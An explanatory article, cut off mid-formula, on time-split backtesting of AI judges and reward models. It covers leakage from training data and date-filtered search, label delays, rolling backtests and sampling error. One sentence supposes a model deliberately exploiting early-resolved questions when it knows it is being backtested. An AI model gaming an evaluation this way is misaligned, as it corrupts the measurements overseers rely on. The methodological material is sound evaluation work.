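# Time-split backtesting of AI supervisors as evidence about their future competence

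## What it means to backtest an AI supervisor

An AI supervisor is an AI model that grades the work of other AI models. Developers use its verdicts to train those models, to choose among their answers, or to approve an answer before anyone acts on it. A time-split backtest estimates how accurate the supervisor will be at a later date. The tester picks a cutoff date, lets the supervisor learn only from older material, and scores it on newer material. The method comes from finance, where analysts test a trading rule on old prices to see how it would have performed. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) apply it to large language models in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They treat a model's accuracy as a series of measurements over time and ask how well the earlier ones predict the later ones.

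### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model that reads a question and one or more answers and gives a verdict. It usually receives two answers and names the better one, sometimes after writing out some reasoning, according to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The model that wrote the answers is called the generator.

Some judges are general-purpose models working from written instructions. Others are specially trained on pairs of answers with a known verdict. Singh and colleagues made their pairs from questions that have an answer key. They drew 20 answers to each question from each generator and paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same generator. A separate model then wrote trial verdicts with reasoning, and they trained the judge either to imitate the right verdicts or to favour them over the wrong ones. Where no answer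 key exists, people usually supply the verdicts by reading two answers and marking the one they prefer.

A reward model returns a number instead of a verdict. Developers use that number as the training signal for a generator, which learns to produce answers that score higher. The reward model itself learns from pairs in which an annotator has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that answer A is the preferred one:

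$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give A a probability of about 73%. Each training pair has a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})})$, which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing reward models on pairs kept out of training and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

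Pairwise accuracy is the share of such test pairs on which the supervisor agrees with the label. A judge agrees when its verdict matches the label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the count for a reward model, in which a pair is correct if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. A supervisor that gets 430 of 500 pairs right has an accuracy of 86%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the useful range is 50% to 100%.

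Several stricter measures exist, with different chance levels. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Singh and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count it only if the judge is right both times. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, though it would score 50% on the ordinary measure if the better answer came first half the time. Malik and colleagues use four answers, one of them correct, for most of their tasks, so chance is also 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy alongside a best-of-four measure, in which one ranking mistake makes the whole question count as wrong. Comparing a supervisor's accuracy at two dates requires using the same measure at both.

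The labels also limit how high a supervisor can score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgments, so two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 model responses for violations of a set of rules. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. On labels of that kind, a score in the high eighties may be about as good as a supervisor can get, whereas with an answer key the highest possible score is close to 100%.

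Accuracy also depends on which cases the tester chose. Malik and colleagues report that leading models on the original RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, scored 20 or more points lower on its successor, which has harder questions.

### Why accuracy at a later date matters

Developers commonly train a supervisor once and keep using it while users ask about new things and new generators replace the ones whose answers it learned from. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" for one result of such a shift, when a fixed judge agrees less with the human standard because the cases it judges have changed.

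There is some direct evidence that this happens. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from weaker generators, and every judge did worse when tested on answers from stronger ones, whichever training method the researchers used. They sorted the generators by ability rather than release date, but the two lined up, so the experiment simulates the passage of time.

Judges are often checked only once. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, compared its judge's verdicts with human labels on 300 answers, all generated by GPT-5.2. The judge was right on 92.67% of them. This reasonably supports using the judge on similar answers in the same benchmark, but gives much weaker support for using it on answers from a generator released a year later.

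If people keep labelling a sample of cases, they can notice a decline in accuracy and correct it. Kleinkop and colleagues test a system that compares a judge's scores with human ones as they accumulate and rewrites the judge's instructions. It can recover lost accuracy, but the experiments used existing annotations as feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that real feedback is sparser, later and noisier. Proposals to defer to AI systems with less human checking would leave fewer people supplying labels, so the evidence of accuracy would have to exist in advance.

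### Random splits and exchangeability

Testers usually estimate accuracy with a random split. They set aside a random sample of the labelled pairs, train the supervisor on the rest and score it on the sample. This gives a fair estimate of future accuracy only if the test cases and the future cases are exchangeable.

A sequence of cases is exchangeable if putting it in a different order leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. In the notation of *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020),

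$$(W_1, \ldots, W_n) \overset{d}{=} (W_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, W_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$, where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Campbell, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Local Exchangeability*, put the idea in words: the order of the observations carries no information about them or about later ones. If that holds, next year's pairs could just as well have turned up in this year's test set, and the supervisor's expected accuracy on them is the same.

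It is not enough for each case to have the same distribution, because the order of the cases can still carry information. Suppose hard questions arrive in runs. Every week may be equally likely to be hard, but one hard week makes another more likely. A test set drawn from an easy run would overstate the supervisor's competence.

Thomas and colleagues recall that the assumption failed in an early competition in reading handwritten characters. Census workers had written the training samples, and high-school students had written the official test samples. Systems with under 1% error on held-out samples from the census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later mixed both groups into the training and test sets when he built MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This made the two sets alike, but a low error rate on the test set is still no evidence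 of how well a system would read a third group's writing.

Dates create the same difficulty. Campbell and colleagues use dated documents as their example of data that nobody can honestly assume is exchangeable. They also observe that documents published a day apart are nearly exchangeable, so they define a weaker property under which swapping two observations changes the probability of any event by no more than a bound set by the distance between their dates. A random split within one week of data may therefore be a good guide to the following week, but it is much less safe over several years.

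How much a random split overstates a model's performance on later data varies. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained language models on news and scientific abstracts up to September 2017 and tested them on documents from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but with some documents from the test years included, as in a random split. The first models had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) between 6% and 16% higher, and the gap was larger for newer test documents. The models were small by present standards and were predicting words, not grading answers, so these figures should not be applied to judges.

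Random splits also tend to raise scores on other kinds of data, with exceptions. *TabReD* (2024), which tests prediction methods on tabular data, found that random splits could make the methods look better than time splits did and could also change their ranking. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests models that predict clicks on advertisements, scoring how well they rank clicked advertisements above unclicked ones on a scale from 0 to 1. From one starting date, the random split raised this score by about 0.014. From another, the difference was below 0.001 and had no consistent sign. Because the effect varies this way, a tester cannot correct a random-split score by subtracting a standard amount.

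### What a time split measures

In an invented example, a company collects pairs dated up to the end of January, sets aside 1,000 of them at random, and trains a judge on the rest. The end of January is the judge's cutoff. The judge gets 86% of the set-aside pairs right. The following December, the company labels 1,000 new pairs, and the judge gets 81% right. The lag, the time between the cutoff and the test material, is between ten and eleven months.

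The 86% score estimates the judge's accuracy on more pairs from the same months, with the same mix of questions and the same generators. It would also estimate the judge's accuracy in December if December's pairs were exchangeable with the earlier ones, but the lower December score is evidence that they are not. With 1,000 pairs in each test, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point fall runs from roughly two points to eight. With 200 pairs in each, it would run from a rise of two points to a fall of twelve, and the company could not rule out chance as the cause of the fall.

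The 81% estimates how accurate a judge that stopped learning in January is on all of December's pairs. The company still has to choose its 1,000 pairs fairly from that month. But with a time split, it measures the judge on December directly, so it does not have to assume that December resembles January.

The five-point fall is harder to interpret, because December's pairs may be more difficult for any judge. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models lose accuracy over time, measures decay in a similar way, as the drop in accuracy from held-out data of the training period to later data. The comparison that Lazaridou and colleagues used can separate the effect of harder pairs from the effect of being out of date. The company would train a second judge of the same kind on the same amount of data, including some pairs from December, and test it on the same 1,000 December pairs. If the second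 judge scores 82%, the first lost about one point because it was out of date, and harder pairs explain the other four. If it scores 86%, being out of date explains the whole fall.

None of these figures is an estimate for the December after that. If the company keeps the same judge, it will by then be almost two years past its cutoff, a lag at which nobody has tested it. If the company trains a new judge each January, the lag will be the same as before, but the company must assume that the questions and answers will change about as much in the coming year as they did in the last one. This is the exchangeability assumption again, applied to whole years instead of single pairs. It may not hold, since two starting dates in the advertising results gave different gaps for the same kinds of model.

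### Three questions about later accuracy

Someone who asks whether a supervisor will stay reliable may be asking any of three questions, and a backtest gives much more evidence about some of them than others.

One question is how accurate the supervisor is on later material that somebody has already collected. A backtest measures this directly, within the limits of its sample, labels and dates.

Another question is how accurate the supervisor will be on cases that arise after the test is finished. This is its forward reliability, and it depends on how the cases change. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes gradual drift from abrupt breaks. Under gradual drift, recent results are informative, and a tester may try to extend a fitted curve. Across 19 models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that older scores predicted later accuracy less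 well. But with abrupt breaks, the weaker property that Campbell and colleagues define does not hold across a date, fixed in advance, on which the distribution may jump. The scheduled release of a new generator looks like such a date.

A backtest leaves open how accurate the supervisor will be in an unprecedented situation, meaning a kind of case absent from both its training data and the backtest. Lazaridou and colleagues give "COVID-19" as an example of a word that did not occur before late 2019. They measured a milder form of the problem using 287 words that were new or suddenly common in their 2018–2019 news articles. Perplexity was about 110 on those words, against 22 on all words. The overall figure gave little sign of this weakness, and the researchers could find it only because the words were in the test documents.

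The invented judge could have a similar weakness. Suppose ten of the 1,000 December pairs had concerned a new kind of case, and the judge had got five of them right instead of its usual eight. Its score would have been 0.3 percentage points lower. If the test had included no such pairs, the score would have been 81% however badly the judge handled them.

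## How to construct a valid time split

A pair usually has at least four dates, though the invented company sorted its pairs by month as if each had only one. The four are when someone wrote the question, when a developer released the generator, when the generator produced the answers, and when an annotator or an answer key supplied the label. Some pairs have a fifth date, when the truth became known, such as the day of an election the question asks about. These dates can be years apart, so a pair can be newer than the supervisor by one date and older by another.

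### The dates of an item and of a supervisor

A supervisor has several dates of its own. Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, and the cutoff that a developer reports often refers to that stage alone. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model on a smaller set of instructions, conversations or labelled pairs, which may be newer. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give both dates for Llama 2, a model from Meta. Its pretraining text ends in September 2022 and its fine-tuning data in July 2023. A tester who used only the earlier date would treat ten months of material as unseen when the model may have learned from some of it. Developers also update some models after release. For a time split, the supervisor's cutoff $c$ is the latest of all these dates:

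$$c = \max(c_{\text{pretraining}},\; c_{\text{fine-tuning}},\; c_{\text{updates}})$$

Which of the item's dates must come after $c$ depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Purpose of the test | Must be later than the supervisor's cutoff | May be earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Grading answers to new questions | Question, answers, label | Generator's release |
| Grading answers from new generators | Generator's release, answers, label | Question |
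| Grading predictions of events | Outcome, and everything written about it | Question, generator's release, answers |

Suppose a judge with a cutoff of January 2025 grades an answer from a generator released in October 2025, and the question is a mathematics problem published with its solution in 2022. This tests the judge on a new generator but not on a new question. The judge may have learned the solution during pretraining, in which case it can pick the right answer without following the working. If instead someone writes a question in November 2025 and a generator released in 2023 answers it, the question is new to the judge, but the judge may have seen thousands of answers in that generator's style.

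Singh and colleagues test these abilities separately. They call accuracy on answers from newer generators "future-proofing" and accuracy on questions the judge did not see in training "question generalization". An unseen question can still be old, so the second measure does not require a time split. A tester who records every date can calculate separate lags for the question and the generator, and check which lag correlates with lower accuracy.

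Predictions need one more check. If the supervisor can look things up while grading, every page it reads must date from before the outcome.

### Leakage from training data

The simplest mistake is to test a model on material from before its training cutoff and tell it to ignore what it knows about later events. Sarkar and Vafa tried this with the largest version of Llama 2, using 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which company managers discussed results with investors. They asked the model to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available up to the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist at the time of the calls, but it appeared in 6.8% of the predictions, compared with 12.2% when the model was not told to ignore later information. The instruction therefore removed less than half of the visible leakage.

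Other leakage is harder to spot. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the risks the model predicted for 2020, compared with 2.2% of those it predicted for 2019 from 2018 calls. Someone who read only one of these predictions might have credited the model with foresight. In Sarkar and Vafa's other experiment, the model picked the winner in 70% to 80% of very close elections to the US House of Representatives, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable. Removing names did not solve the problem either, since GPT-4 could still identify the company in 70% of the passages.

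A judge could benefit from hindsight in the same way. If it compares two analyses written in 2019, it might prefer the one that mentions supply shortages because it has learned what happened in 2020, and the backtest would count that preference as good judgment.

The tester therefore needs a model whose training ended before the test material begins, and the reported cutoff is only a rough guide. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates a model's effective cutoff by measuring which version of a regularly updated source, such as Wikipedia, the model predicts best. For many models the estimate was far from the reported date, partly because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives three cutoffs for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. OpenAI declares July 2024, the benchmark detects September 2023, and the model outputs September 2021 when prompted for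 its cutoff.

If a model's knowledge thins out before the declared cutoff, nothing leaks, but the tester underestimates the lag. Pairs from January 2025 would be six months past the declared cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B and sixteen months past the detected cutoff. If the knowledge runs beyond the declared cutoff, the score may be too high. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a possible case in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They could not confirm a leak, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model may have guessed the day.

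Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the reported cutoff, or starting the test after the model's release, since its weights cannot contain anything later. This works only if the provider does not give the model newer information. Providers often begin every conversation with standing instructions that can contain recent news. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, writes in *Backtesting with LLMs*, an account of its own methods, that small fine-tuning updates could also add recent information, though it has not seen this happen in its tests.

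Training a model from scratch on old text gives the tester more control, but the dates on the documents may be wrong. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers meant to train only on English text from before 1931. They also built a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The larger version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers say such facts can get in through modern documents with false dates, or through introductions and footnotes added later to old books. They want to measure how well the model anticipates later events, and leaked facts would inflate the result.

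Correct dates do not rule out leakage if someone chose the documents with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old financial news that covers only companies still in business years later. Every article predates the cutoff, but a model trained on the collection would predict better results for small companies than they actually had. A judge trained only on answers from generators that later became popular would have a similar problem.

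Leakage can also come from a newer model used in fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues wrote their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, grade talkie's answers, and trained talkie to get better grades. They acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits, and the smaller version wrote in numbered lists after the training.

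He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, tried to keep later knowledge out of both stages of training. GPT-3 had written some of their instruction data, so they used GPT-4.1 to screen out conversations that referred to anything after 1999. They kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 passed with its highest confidence score. As a check, they gave models with different cutoffs a list of US presidents and asked for the next name. No model correctly named the winner of an election held after its cutoff. This suggests that plain facts did not leak, but it does not prove that nothing did, and the check does not cover tastes or standards.

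For a supervisor, leaked standards of judgment matter more than leaked facts, such as who became president. A judge that learns from a newer model's verdicts may pick up a later idea of what makes a good answer. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the judges learned from trial verdicts written by a separate model. Anyone backtesting such a judge should include the other model's cutoff when calculating $c$.

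Strict control of dates also produces weaker models. He et al. compared their chat models with a small Qwen model trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic evaluator preferred their models' answers only 13% to 17% of the time. A clean backtest of such a model is some evidence about time splits in general, but weak evidence about the much larger models that developers use as judges.

### Leakage from search tools

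Some supervisors search the web to check facts before giving a verdict. In a backtest, the search must return only what was available on the earlier date, and testers often rely on a search engine's date filter for this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They retrieved about 100 pages per question from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These are estimates, because a language model did the scoring and matched human labels on 76% of a sample.

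The later information got past the filters in several ways:

- A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, because its owners had kept updating it.
- An article from 2016 had a box of related stories beside it, including one about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as its last update also reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A history of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which was enough to answer a question about whether there would be one.

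El Lahib and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving a model different sets of pages and scoring its forecasts. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The model averaged 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong evidence or the answer itself. All 93 questions in this experiment had at least one page that gave the answer, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

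Search results leak more for older questions, since website owners have had longer to update the pages. About 46% of the Google results for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. This can distort a comparison over time, because a judge with constant ability would get more help on the 2021 cases and would appear to get worse.

Even if page content is filtered perfectly, the ranking of search results can reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute came up prominently. The pages were old, but the search engine probably ranked them highly because later events had made people interested in them.

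*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences. The system filters search results by date, has a language model check them for later information, limits other data sources to the same date, and blocks the websites that publish the outcomes. FutureSearch instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages when it first asks a question, and the forecasting system later searches only those. This is safer, but somebody has to save the pages at the time, so a company that wants to backtest a judge with search tools next year would have to start collecting them now.

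### Where the labels come from

A tester needs true labels for cases from after the split. Answer keys and annotators can supply them soon after the answers are written. Later events can also supply them, by showing whether a prediction came true or whether software failed.

Labels from later events do not depend on an annotator's opinion, but they take time to arrive, some longer than others. If the tester uses only the cases that already have labels, the sample is biased. Suppose a judge approves or rejects software changes, and labels for 70% of them arrive within three months. The judge is right on 90% of those. The remaining 30% contain subtler problems that take a year to appear, and the judge is right on only 60% of them. Its overall accuracy is 81%, but a backtest run after three months would show 90%.

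The fact that a question resolved before its deadline can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. A model can exploit this deliberately only if it knows it is being backtested, but a supervisor trained on such data could learn the pattern without knowing the reason for it.

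Writing the questions afterwards causes a related bias, because testers tend to draw them from the news, which mostly reports things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right in one dataset made this way. They also point out that a company that closes early in the year gets little coverage afterwards, so few people would think to write a question about its third-quarter revenue, even though that would have been an ordinary question before the closure.

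Their remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For the software judge, this means choosing a waiting period, say a year, and including every change at least that old, whether or not a problem has appeared. But the newest cases are then a year old, and the generators that wrote them may no longer be in use.

Cheap labels bring errors of their own. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1% to 5% in an earlier dataset for which a search system had determined the outcomes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the judge's own mistakes, a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 77%:

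$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

If the labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the judge, the score will be too high instead.

### Proof of Time

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built around these requirements, that tests how well language models judge scientific work. Each item consists of the evidence available at a time $t_0$, a question, and an answer based on what had happened by a later time $t_1$. For most models, $t_0$ is January 2025 and $t_1$ is October or November 2025.

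The models work in a sealed environment without internet access, where they can read the supplied files and run calculations. In one group of tasks, a model sees four papers and must predict which will receive the most citations. The four papers come from the same conference and year, so none benefits from having appeared earlier. The researchers left EMNLP 2025 out of these tasks because it took place too close to $t_1$ for citations to accumulate. In other tasks, a model must determine which award a paper received, which of several anonymous papers a professor wrote, or how well a system scored on a benchmark.

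For the awards task, Ye and colleagues added a diagnostic split, asking the same question about 197 papers from 2021 to 2024, whose awards the models could have seen in training, and 122 papers from 2025. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the 2025 papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did, falling from 47.2% to 29.5%, but only three of the eleven models scored lower on the newer papers. Seven scored higher, including GPT-5.2, which rose from 3.5% to 28.7%, and one got nothing right on either set.

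The researchers warn that the two sets may differ in difficulty or composition, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory. The very low scores are also odd, because picking one of the four award levels at random would be right about 25% of the time. Some models may have run out of allowed steps before answering, which happened in more than a quarter of the runs the researchers examined across the benchmark. The diagnostic split is still worth copying because a large fall in scores is a reason to look for leakage, although leakage is possible even without a fall.

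Proof of Time also shows how hard it is to get every date right. The evidence for the citation task includes citation counts from October 2025, nine months after $t_0$. These counts are for older papers, so they do not reveal the answers, but they may show which topics became popular in 2025. Ye and colleagues moved $t_0$ to September 2025 for GPT-5.2 because its training cutoff is 31 August, but two of the three conferences, NAACL and ACL, had already announced their awards by then. They treat the other models as having cutoffs before January 2025, but FutureSearch gives July 2025 for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model got only 2.5% of the 2025 awards right, so it does not seem to have benefited.

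### Moving the split forward

A single time split gives the accuracy of one supervisor over one later period, and that period may have been unusual. In a rolling backtest, the tester repeats the exercise with several cutoffs. The first supervisor learns from everything up to the end of 2022, say, and the tester scores it on each later year. The next learns from everything up to the end of 2023, and so on. If $A(s,t)$ is the accuracy in period $t$ of a supervisor with cutoff $s$, the average accuracy at lag $k$ is

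$$\bar{A}(k) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{s} A(s, s+k)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of supervisors tested at that lag. Plotting this average against $k$ gives the elapsed-time curve.

Some invented results show a difficulty with the average.

| Supervisor's cutoff | Accuracy in 2023 | Accuracy in 2024 | Accuracy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| End of 2023 | – | 83% | 77% |
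| End of 2024 | – | – | 80% |

Averaging by lag gives 82.3% in the first year after the cutoff, 78.5% in the second and 74% in the third, a fall of more than eight points. But the third-year figure comes only from 2025, and that year's cases seem to have been harder, since even the newest supervisor scored just 80% on them. On the 2025 cases alone, the figures are 80%, 77% and 74%, a fall of six points. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by comparing lags only over periods for which they have results at every lag.

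They also use another correction, in an experiment with small language models that each learned from a single year of web text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. From the loss of a model trained on year $s$ and tested on year $t$, they subtract the loss of the model trained on year $t$ itself:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

The remaining drop in performance comes from having learned from the wrong year. The invented company's second judge, trained partly on pairs from December, served the same purpose. Thomas and colleagues found that models did worse on years after their training data than on years equally far before it. Scoring new judges on old cases would therefore make the decline look too small, so a tester who is short of data should not fill the gaps that way.

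A rolling backtest needs a supervisor for each cutoff, and each supervisor needs a base model with a matching cutoff. Fine-tuning the same base model on older pairs is not enough, since a base model with a cutoff in 2025 has already read text from 2023 and 2024. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained suitable base models for every yearly cutoff from 1999 to 2024, and Yan and Tang, in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve from scratch with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. These models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A developer who wants results for large supervisors can keep old versions and test them as new material arrives, which takes as long as the longest lag it wants to measure.

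The test periods should not overlap, because the same cases would then enter the average several times and make the result look more certain than it is. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a benchmark, TIME, that uses non-overlapping periods for this reason across 98 forecasting tasks. Paleka and colleagues add that the cutoff must move with the test period. Otherwise, one large event unknown at the cutoff, such as the result of a presidential election, could affect every period at once.

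### Sampling error

Even with a valid split, the measured accuracy depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. If a supervisor's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of 80% and 400 pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400} = 0.02$, or two percentage points. The measured score will fall between about 76% and 84% in 95% of such tests. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Spreading the 400 pairs over twelve months would leave about 33 a month and give each monthly score a standard error of seven points, so a fall of five points from one month to the next would be little evidence of a real decline.

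Applied to the diagnostic split in Proof of Time, the same formula gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash's two scores. The actual difference was 17.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a difference in difficulty could still explain it.

Pairs that share a question are not independent, because a judge that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 100 questions, with four pairs each, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then multiplied by $1 + (4-1) \times 0.5 = 2.5$, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 3.2.

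If a judge's true accuracy varies from month to month with a standard deviation of three points, a test on 4,800 pairs from a single month estimates its typical accuracy with an error of about three points, however carefully the annotators work. Spreading the same number of pairs over twelve unrelated months reduces the error to about one point. Labeling a few cases from each of many months therefore usually gives a better estimate of later accuracy than labeling many cases from only a few months.

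### Choosing the best of many judges

Developers usually test several versions of a judge, with different instructions, training sets and base models, and keep the one with the best score. On average, that score overstates the judge's true performance, because the winning version is likely to have benefited from luck as well as ability.

Suppose that a company tests 20 judges, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on separate samples of 400 pairs. The scores will vary with a standard error of two points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best judge is expected to score

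$$80 + 1.87 \times 2 \approx 83.7\%$$

The company would seem to have found a judge almost four points better than the rest, but that judge's expected score on new pairs would be 80%. With 100 judges, the best score would be about 85%. If all 20 judges take the same test, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the best score is less inflated. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the winner's expected score on that test would be about 82.6%.

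Overfitting to a backtest can happen even if no later information reaches any of the models. Researchers in finance have studied the problem for decades, and Thomas and colleagues cite White (2000) and Bailey and colleagues (2017) as inspiring their use of backtesting. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of it in forecasting contests. When many answers depend on one event, such as an election, a forecaster who answers as if one result were certain has a better chance of coming first than one who gives honest probabilities. The leader of a large contest is therefore likely to be overrated. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, since a forecaster is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

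A developer can also overfit with a single judge. If they read through its mistakes on the December pairs and rewrite its instructions to prevent them, December has become training material, and the judge's cutoff has moved to the end of the month. The usual protection is to set aside the most recent period, make all the choices using earlier periods, and then score only the chosen judge, once, on the period set aside. The developer should also report how many versions they tried, since a score of 84% on 400 pairs is much better evidence for the only judge tested than for the best of 20.

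## New questions, stronger answers and changed standards

A judge can lose accuracy over a year because people ask about new subjects, because newer generators write answers that are harder to grade, or because the correct verdict has changed. A backtest usually gives one figure for the combined effect. The cause matters because collecting answers from the latest generators will do little good if the problem is that the labels follow an outdated rule.

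### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose that in 2019 a judge grades answers about Chinese inheritance law. A user asks whether a man's niece can inherit from him in place of her mother, his only sister, who died before him. The man left no surviving wife, children or parents. One generated answer is "yes" and the other is "no", each with reasons. Under the Succession Law of the time, only descendants of the man's children could inherit in this way, so the judge should prefer "no".

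The question might change while everything else stays the same. For example, another user might ask who inherits a dead relative's cryptocurrency. The generator and the law are the same as before, but the judge's training data contained nothing similar.

Or only the answers might change. Someone asks about the niece again, and a newer generator replies. The older generator's wrong answer relied on a nonexistent rule, while the newer generator's wrong answer quotes the correct article but misreads one clause. The correct answer is still "No", but the newer generator's mistake is harder to find.

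Finally, the standard might change. On 1 January 2021 the Civil Code replaced the Succession Law, and its Article 1128 also lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place. If the man dies after that date, the correct answer is "yes". The correct verdict is then reversed, even though the question and both answers can be word for word the same. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this change as one of its examples.

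Singh and colleagues describe the inputs to a pairwise judge as a product of distributions:

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions and $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution of answers, which appears twice because the judge compares two of them. Their notation leaves the standard out, since their labels come from fixed answer keys. With the standard included, a judge's accuracy at time $t$ is

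$$A(t) = P\big(\hat{V}(Q, R_1, R_2) = V_t(Q, R_1, R_2)\big), \qquad Q \sim \mathcal{Q}_t, \quad R_1, R_2 \sim \mathcal{R}_t$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V_t$ is the correct verdict at that time. If nobody updates the judge, $\hat{V}$ stays the same while $\mathcal{Q}_t$, $\mathcal{R}_t$ and $V_t$ may all change.

### Judging stronger generators

In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues changed only the answers. They measured each generator's ability by its pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. On DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, four weak generators scored between 17% and 26%, and five strong ones scored between 42% and 50%.

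They made judges from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B (8 billion parameters each) and Mistral-24B (24 billion). They trained one version of each to imitate GPT-4o's correct verdicts (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), another to favour those verdicts over its incorrect ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and a third with both methods. Each judge was trained on 70,000 pairs, all written by weak generators or all by strong ones, and none by its own base model. The weak and strong test sets had 2,500 pairs each and covered the same questions, none of which appeared in training.

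If $J_{\text{weak}}$ is a judge trained on weak generators' answers and $\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}$ is accuracy on strong generators' answers, the main measures are

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

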